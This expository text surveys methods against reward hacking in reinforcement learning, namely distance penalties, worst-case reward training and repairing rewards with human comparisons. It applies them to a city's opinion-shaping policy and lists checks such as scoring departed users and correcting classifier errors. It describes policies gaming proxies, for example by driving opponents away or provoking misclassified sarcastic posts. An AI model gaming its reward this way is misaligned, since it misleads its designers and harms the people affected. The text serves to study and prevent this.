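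*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a search for such ranges in four small grid worlds. Each test compared a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any weight on the √χ² penalty would rank the third policy highest. When the policies chose actions at random in proportion to how promising each looked, a suitable weight existed in all ten runs of one world and in no runs of the other three. When they took the most promising action except for occasional random ones, a suitable weight existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four worlds. The test only ranks three finished policies, so training with a penalty might still find a decent compromise. But the results suggest that the penalty often suppresses good new behaviour along with reward hacking.

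Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an environment where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but the guaranteed improvement is never above zero. There, the designer avoids hacking but can't confirm any progress.

### Training against the worst plausible goal

The penalty comes from a lower bound, which may be more pessimistic than necessary. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case instead. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, find the one under which the new policy scores lowest, and train the policy to maximise that reward.

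The worst reward has a simple form. It follows the proxy as far as the correlation requires, and otherwise assigns low values to the situations that the new policy visits much more often than the base policy does. If z is the policy's improvement on the proxy, in standard deviations, its guaranteed improvement on the true reward is

r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

also in standard deviations. The z² is new. Part of the distance from the base policy comes simply from spending more time where the proxy is high, and the correlation already limits how bad the true reward can be there. Only the rest of the distance is open to the worst case.

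For public meetings, this formula guarantees an improvement of at least 2.08 on the true goal, compared with 1.79 from the earlier bound. For driving opponents away, the formula allows the true goal to fall by at most 13.8 from the base policy's level. It actually falls by 13.2, which is close to the worst case for a correlation of 0.84.

Liu and colleagues used the same five tasks, with base policies that scored slightly differently. They chose the r with the best worst-case return, a method that does not require the true reward. The last column lists which of nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, produced a policy with a higher true return than the base policy.

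| Task | Base policy | Distance penalty | Worst-case training | Values of r that beat the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Neither method is clearly better by the true reward. The distance penalty also did slightly better on chatbot replies, with 16.51 against 16.32, but it had an advantage because its weight was again chosen using the true reward. Worst-case training needs a good value of r, and the right range differs between tasks. In the tomato task, r = 0.4 gave 8.24 and r = 0.7 gave 0.16. However, the selection rule found a value of r that beat the base policy every time.

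The new method's main advantage is in the worst case. In the traffic task, at an assumed correlation of 0.3, the worst-case return was −268 standard deviations with the new method and about −51,000 with the distance penalty. Both are far below zero, which is what a policy that copied the base policy would score. The worst-case returns at the chosen r were also negative in the other three tasks in the table, so training did not find the policy with the best worst-case return. The policies did beat the base policy on the true reward, but this was not guaranteed. The worst-case figures also leave out situations that the base policy never visited, where the correlation sets no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

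Considering every possible reward can make a policy too cautious, so Liu and colleagues also tried a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For the bus lane, these features might be the share of supporters, polarisation and the number of people who leave. The designer can see from the worst-case weights which feature the policy is neglecting. In the pandemic task, this version had the best true return, −9.90. Its advantage in the worst case shrank when the evaluation used features missing from training, so it helps most when the designer's list of features is nearly complete.

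### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

Both methods above leave the proxy's mistakes in place and make the policy wary of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the mistakes instead, by adding a learned term g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The process starts with g at zero. The designer trains a policy on the current reward, runs it alongside a reference policy, and asks people which of two runs they prefer, one from each policy. A neural network then learns a new g from all the answers so far, and the cycle repeats. The method assumes that people choose the better run more reliably when the difference is large:

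P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the true returns of the two runs.

When people prefer the plan with the lower proxy score, their answer alone does not show which score is wrong. Suppose the city's policy drives opponents away, which the proxy scores at 17, while the reference policy hands out leaflets, which it scores at 5, and people prefer the leaflets. One correction is to raise the score for leaflets above 17, but the next policy would then do nothing but hand out leaflets. Another is to lower the score for driving opponents away below 5, and the next policy would then hold public meetings, the best of the four plans.

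Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues bias their method towards lowering scores. Training fits g to the answers and also keeps it small on both runs when the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. When the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, training keeps g small only on the preferred run, so most of the correction falls on the other one. This suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly, which they think covers most known cases of reward hacking. The terms that keep g small fade as data accumulate, so the method can eventually raise scores too.

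The same design can stop correcting the proxy too early. If street stalls were better than public meetings, the repaired policy would still hold meetings, because people would prefer meetings to leaflets, the proxy would already rank them that way, and nothing would prompt a further correction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers, comparisons between all the runs the two policies can produce, and people who judge each run by how far its choices fell short of the best available ones. In their experiments, which did not meet these conditions, a program compared the runs by their total true reward, with some random errors in its answers.

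After the first two repairs, the method beat every alternative in the pandemic, diabetes and tomato tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone and using a distance penalty without any new feedback. By the end, the method matched or beat all of them and outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

The method also worked about as well with a reference policy that acted at random, because the reference only has to provide a contrast. The proxy does have to contain some information about the goal. With a random reward in its place, the method failed to reach a near-optimal result in the tomato task. Performance also fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the answers, which reduces the chance that people judge a pair correctly from, for example, 90% to 75%. In the diabetes task, training a policy on the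 repaired reward for much longer than during the repairs eventually made its results worse, so a designer can't assume that a repaired reward is safe to optimise without limit.

### Choosing a base policy for an opinion network

None of these experiments involved opinions, and their tasks had base policies that a designer could reasonably trust. Laidlaw and colleagues built base policies by imitating a standard model of human driving, a tuned insulin controller, and a mixture of hand-written and real government lockdown strategies. For the tomato task, they trained the base policy on the true reward and then added random actions.

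A city has no comparable record of good campaigns on a polarised network. If it used the platform's existing feed instead, "no reward hacking" would only mean that the new policy was no worse than that feed, which is the same problem as with safe shifts.

The base policy also has to include some randomness in its choices. *PACIFIER* is deterministic, so it produces only one sequence of choices on a given network. A policy penalised for departing from it could only copy that sequence, because any other would be infinitely far from it.

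Even with a varied base policy, a network of 2,000 people with continuous opinions will almost never be in the same state twice, so the designer has to compare summaries of the network, such as the share, polarisation and the number of people who have left. The guarantee still holds if the proxy and the true goal depend only on those summaries. If the summary leaves out departures, a policy that drives opponents away may look ordinary.

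The repair method is better suited to cases where no trusted base policy is available, because a random policy may be enough for comparison. The result is then guaranteed only to be at least as good as acting at random.

### Estimating the correlation

The two methods that limit optimisation require a value for r, which is defined using the true goal. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the true reward in a sample of the base policy's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval for r. The city could follow some past campaigns with a careful survey of hostility and trust. If 30 campaigns gave a correlation of 0.84, the standard 95% interval would run from 0.69 to 0.92. The corresponding penalty weights are about 3.0 and 1.6, and the city would hold public meetings with either.

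Rare events can distort the estimate. There is a 74% chance that none of the 30 campaigns would drive opponents away. The correlation among the other three plans is 0.99, so the recommended weight would then be only 0.58. With that weight, even if the distances were measured correctly, the best randomised policy would drive opponents away in about 8% of campaigns, twice as often as with the proper weight. The confidence interval does little to guard against this error, because it reflects only the behaviour in the sample.

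If the city can't measure its goal even occasionally, it has to guess r. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known, but in their pandemic and diabetes tasks, every value of 0.6 or below produced a policy worse than the base policy.

### When the policy changes the people who judge it

Repairing the reward with comparisons avoids estimating r, but it relies on people's judgement, which an intervention policy may alter because it is designed to change what people think. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated judges who always applied the same true reward, so their experiments could not reveal this problem.

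Suppose the city asks its ten residents to compare plan A with no campaign, and each resident prefers whichever outcome leaves their own side stronger. Before the campaign, four are supporters, so the panel rejects plan A by six votes to four. Plan A turns three doubtful residents into supporters, and if the city asks the same panel afterwards, it approves the plan by seven to three. The proxy also ranks plan A above no campaign, so with only the later vote, the repair method would correct nothing. If the city had asked both times, the method would pool the contradictory answers as though the residents had not changed.

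A simulator helps because people can compare simulated campaigns before any policy has influenced them. For a policy already in use, the city could recruit a panel in advance and keep its members out of the campaign, or ask people from elsewhere. But panel members may still hear about the campaign from friends, and outsiders may not know which changes matter locally.

The panel's task would also be much harder than judging two chatbot replies. Each round of repair used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At two minutes each, the pandemic comparisons would take more than 200 hours. Nobody can take in 200 steps of a conversation among thousands of people in two minutes, so the panel would see a summary. If the summary shows only the share and polarisation, the panel cannot object to opponents having left, and the repaired reward would still allow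 it.

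## Checking a trained policy against measures it was not trained on

A policy trained to raise the share of supporters will usually raise it, so a higher share is weak evidence that the city got what it wanted. The city needs measures that were not used in training, and it should write down in advance which results would stop deployment. Each of the seven checks below compares the policy with an alternative, usually doing nothing, from the same starting network and over several runs. The city can run them in a simulator first, then repeat most of them in a small trial with real people.

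### 1. Score everyone who was there at the start

Before each run, the city lists everyone in the network. At the end it scores the whole list, including people who left or stopped posting. A simulator can supply everyone's final opinion, but a real trial usually leaves some missing, so the city has to calculate a range of possible scores.

Suppose 50 of 100 residents support the bus lane at the start. At the end, 80 residents are still posting and 48 of them are supporters, so support seems to have risen from 50% to 60%. The real share could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the 20 missing residents supports the lane, to 68%, if all of them do.

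Real trials lose many participants. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the browser extension, 9,386 stayed long enough to be counted, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. Such losses matter most when they differ between groups, and the researchers found no sign that they did.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Of the people who had to change feeds, 22.7% dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. To test whether this slight difference mattered, the researchers calculated Lee bounds. They removed people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups had lost the same proportion, taking those with the highest scores in one calculation and those with the lowest in another.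 The two results bracket the true effect, provided that changing feeds doesn't make some people more likely to drop out and others less likely.

The check also needs a list of measures for links that were not used in training. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* attributes political sorting partly to users who block accounts from the other side, but in many simulators people keep every link a policy gives them.

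The city should not deploy the policy if its gain disappears when everyone is included in the measurement. If the range is too wide to tell whether the gain disappears, a clearly higher rate of departures under the policy is enough reason not to deploy it.

### 2. Compare public posts with private answers

In a simulator, the innate opinions serve as the private answers. In a trial, the city needs an anonymous survey that people don't associate with the campaign. If the city's goal concerns beliefs or a secret ballot, it should stop when only the public score improves.

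The survey should ask for people's own opinions, because their impressions of a debate can change even when their opinions don't. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 people each spend ten minutes on a simulated platform where 30 artificial accounts had argued about universal basic income. Participants who saw extreme, confrontational accounts rated the debate's polarisation at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among those who saw moderate ones. Their own opinions on basic income did not change significantly more than those of the other group.

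A small survey can also miss a real effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts in the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. A language model picked out political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic feeling, and a browser extension moved them down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another. In the first experiment, which had 727 participants, people who saw fewer of these posts for a week felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree thermometer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). With a quarter as many participants, the margin of error would have been about twice as wide and the same effect would not have been significant.

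### 3. Switch the intervention off and measure again

In the two-person example, raising the tie weight from 1 to 10 moves expressed opinions from ±0.33 to ±0.05, but they return to ±0.33 when the weight goes back to 1.

The timing of the second measurement matters. If both people update together, their opinions go from ±0.05 to ±0.48, then ±0.26 and ±0.37, before settling at ±0.33. Measuring after one update would make it look as if the policy had left them further apart than they were before it intervened.

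Once opinions settle, the designer can calculate

retained share = (m_off − m_before) / (m_on − m_before)

where the three values of m are the measure before the intervention, while it is running and after it stops. For the two people, the retained share is zero. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first persuasion experiment, it was 36% to 42% after a month. A city that wants lasting support should stop if this number is close to zero.

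A city that can keep the intervention running may accept a relapse. Stray and colleagues similarly defend their small effect by arguing that a platform can use a new ranking indefinitely. They contrast it with the mostly one-off treatments in a recent meta-analysis, which produced an average shift of 5.4 points. That meta-analysis raised serious doubts about how long such effects last. But Stray and colleagues surveyed people while the new rankings were still running, so their results do not show what would happen if a platform switched back.

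Piccardi and colleagues did not test persistence either, though they found a possible sign that the effects on emotion fade. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw less hostile content reported feeling less angry and less sad. In the survey after the experiment, which asked about emotions over the previous week, those differences were not significant.

Switching the policy off also tests whether the city can undo a harmful effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that in summer 2023, switching X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching users from the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological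 feed.

However, nobody in that study had the algorithm switched on and then off. The two results come from different groups of users, who may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The finding is still a reason to run a second version of the test that stops the policy's actions but leaves the new ties in place, because resetting every tie would hide any effect that persists through the accounts people chose to follow. If a harmful effect persists in that version, the city should not try the policy on real people, even briefly.

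### 4. Save the policy at several stages of training

The designer can save copies of the policy during training, test each one, and plot the proxy beside the independent measures. Invented results for the bus lane might look like this:

| Stage of training | Share of supporters | Hostility, 0 to 100 | Residents who left, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 50 | 0 |
| Early | 52% | 47 | 0 |
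| Middle | 61% | 48 | 1 |
| Late | 70% | 58 | 6 |

The late copy should not be used, even though it has the best proxy score. The middle copy is harder to judge because a one-point difference in hostility could be noise, so the designer should repeat the whole training run several times. If, in most runs, hostility starts to rise before the share reaches a useful level, no copy is suitable and the reward needs repair.

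The plot should include quantities that the reward ignores, such as the average opinion, which shifted in *PolicySim* although nothing in the reward favoured either side.

Once the city has chosen the early copy for its low hostility, hostility no longer provides an independent check on the policy. With enough copies to choose from, one will score well on any measure by luck. The city should therefore hold back at least one measure, such as trust between neighbours, and look at it only after choosing a copy.

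### 5. Repeat the test under another model of opinion

A policy trained in a Friedkin-Johnsen simulator has only met people whom contact draws together. Other models behave differently. Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, review several, including bounded confidence, in which people respond only to opinions within some distance R of their own:

change in xᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(xⱼ − xᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢ)

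Here xᵢ is person i's opinion, N is the number of people, and φ is 1 when the two opinions are less than R apart and 0 otherwise. The population often ends up in several clusters that no longer influence each other.

A designer can also build a model in which contact with opponents hardens views. Suppose a policy links a supporter at +0.6 with an opponent at −0.6. In this model, each contact moves each person away from the other by a tenth of the distance between them, until they reach the ends of the scale.

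| Model | Opinions after the link | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| No link | ±0.6 | 0.36 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, tie weight 1 | ±0.2 | 0.04 |
| Bounded confidence, R = 1 | ±0.6 | 0.36 |
| Hardening, after three contacts | ±1 | 1.00 |

The same action is a success, a waste of effort or a disaster, depending on the model.

The best-known evidence for hardening comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). In late 2017, the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side, although participants did not know this in advance.

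Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale, relative to the control group. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect was 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every question about the account's tweets.

That increase alone does not show that closer reading hardened people more. The method attributes the whole group's shift to those who complied, so a narrower definition of compliance produces a larger estimate. For example, 121 of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group met an intermediate definition. Dividing the whole group's shift of 0.12 by 121/316 gives 0.31, the effect reported for those 121.

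Bail and colleagues also could not identify the cause. People may have reacted to the extra politics in their feeds, or to hearing from political elites, who tend to be more polarised than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues mention that two studies had failed to replicate an earlier finding that factual corrections backfire.

Later field evidence mostly weighs against a general hardening effect. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the other side reduced hostility between the parties. Stray and colleagues put that reduction at 0.96 points on the 100-point thermometer. The two results are compatible, because the Twitter experiment measured policy positions and the Facebook experiment measured feelings about people, and a news outlet may provoke less resistance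 than an opposing politician.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a larger experiment that did measure how extreme people's views were. During the 2020 US election, the experiment cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. They saw more content from the other side, but the change had no measurable effect on ideological extremity, hostility or six other attitudes. Whether people's views harden therefore seems to depend on the person and the source.

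It is still worth testing for, at a realistic strength. Converted to a scale from −1 to +1, the 0.12-point shift among Republicans is 0.04 after a month, far less than in the hardening model above. The designer can also calculate how many people would have to harden before a policy did harm. Suppose contact moves most people from ±0.6 to ±0.5 but pushes a fraction q to ±0.8. Polarisation then rises above its starting value of 0.36 when

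0.25(1 − q) + 0.64q > 0.36

or when q is more than about 28%.

Simulating users with language models would not settle whether the real fraction is above that level, because the result depends on the model. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, simulated users moved further towards their own side after 27% of opposing messages with DeepSeek, 31% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40% with GPT-4o-mini. If users softened after all the other messages, the policy would narrowly pass with DeepSeek and fail with the other two models. A policy is not ready to deploy if it does worse than no intervention under any assumption that the field evidence leaves open.

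### 6. Check the stance classifier against human labels

When a classifier supplies the opinion scores, people should label a random sample of posts written with and without the policy, without knowing which are which. Let t be the proportion of supporters whom the classifier counts as supporters, and f the proportion of everyone else whom it also counts as supporters. If the real share is p, then

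measured share = tp + f(1 − p)

and therefore

p = (measured share − f) / (t − f)

Suppose real support is 40% throughout, and the classifier's true-positive rate t is 0.9 and its false-positive rate f is 0.1. The measured share is then 42%. The policy provokes many sarcastic posts that the classifier labels as supportive, which raises f to 0.3 and the measured share to 54%. Correcting with the old error rates gives 55%, which exaggerates the false gain further. Correcting with the new ones gives 40%. The error rates therefore have to be estimated from labelled posts written under the policy, and if the gain disappears after this correction, deployment should stop.

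Human labels contain errors too. Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, used French Twitter accounts labelled by party, with 89% agreement between annotators. If a classifier differs from labels of that quality by a few percentage points, a designer cannot tell whether the mistakes are the classifier's or the annotators'.

### 7. Give each condition the same amount of exposure

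A policy may do better than no intervention just because it makes people see more posts. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* shows how much this can matter. In its simulations, language models played 100 users discussing remote work. One kind of recommender added links between users, and another showed individual posts to extra people. Each came in two versions, one that selected people with many shared contacts and one that also favoured similar opinions.

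After 200 steps, the variance of opinions averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. But the recommenders had also delivered more posts. When the researchers stopped each recommender at the number of exposures reached without recommendations, after about 113 steps on average, the variance was 0.68 to 0.72, or 0.04 to 0.08 higher than without recommendations. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, about 0.15, although matching the starting conditions removes some of that noise.

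The number of messages alone can also shift the average opinion. In tests across many combinations of opinions, the average shift per message was +0.022 with GPT-4.1-mini and −0.029 with DeepSeek. If the drift stayed constant, ten extra messages per person would raise the mean by 0.22 with GPT-4.1-mini, whatever the policy chose to show. A policy rewarded for support could therefore learn to send more messages of every kind.

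The right comparison for this check is a random policy that sends each person as many posts as the learned policy does. Matching only the total number of posts is not enough, because a policy can concentrate its posts on a few people. If the learned policy does no better than the random one, the city has no reason to use it.

### How far simulated people stand in for real ones

Passing these checks in a simulator is reassuring only if the simulated people resemble real ones. Vendeville tested the voter model against Twitter users from the 2017 French presidential election. In the model, users repeatedly copy the opinions of accounts they retweet, while official party accounts never change theirs. For 92.5% of users, the party the model predicted they would support most often in the long run matched the human label.

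Much of that success came from the data. Among the 73% of users who had retweeted party accounts directly, the model was right for 96.2%, but simply picking the party they retweeted most was right for 95.1%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of network, falling to 84.2% with follows and to 64.4% with mentions, which people often use to attack opponents.

More importantly for an intervention, the test did not change anyone's network. People may retweet a party because they already support it, so a model can recover their opinions from their retweets and still be wrong about what would happen if a policy showed them different posts.

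Language models can respond to a post's wording, which a formula that receives only the author's stance ignores. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, adding a dismissive sentence to a post cut the average movement towards its author from 0.23 to 0.06. In El and Zou's human test, real readers shared the simulated audience's preferences, though only for sales pitches.

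But these simulated users seem far too easy to move. After a single post, even the most stubborn changed their opinions by an average of 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the model. The Republicans in the experiment by Bail and colleagues moved by 0.04 on the same scale after a month. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the simulated changes count movement in both directions, while the Republicans' figure is a net shift that includes people who declined the offer. The gap is still a reason not to estimate the size of a real effect from a simulation.

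Experiments on real feeds give a better idea of how large the effects are, and they find small ones. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of participants' exposure to the hostile posts, and participants' warmth rose by two degrees. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on policy opinions but none on hostility between the parties, so a trial that measured only hostility would have missed it.

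These experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals while nearly everyone around them carried on as before. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because users would pass on different posts and creators would adapt, but their design could not measure this. An intervention policy relies on this kind of spread from person to person. A city could adjust its simulator until individual responses match the field results, but to test the spread it would have to assign whole neighbourhoods, rather than individual residents, to the policy or the control group.
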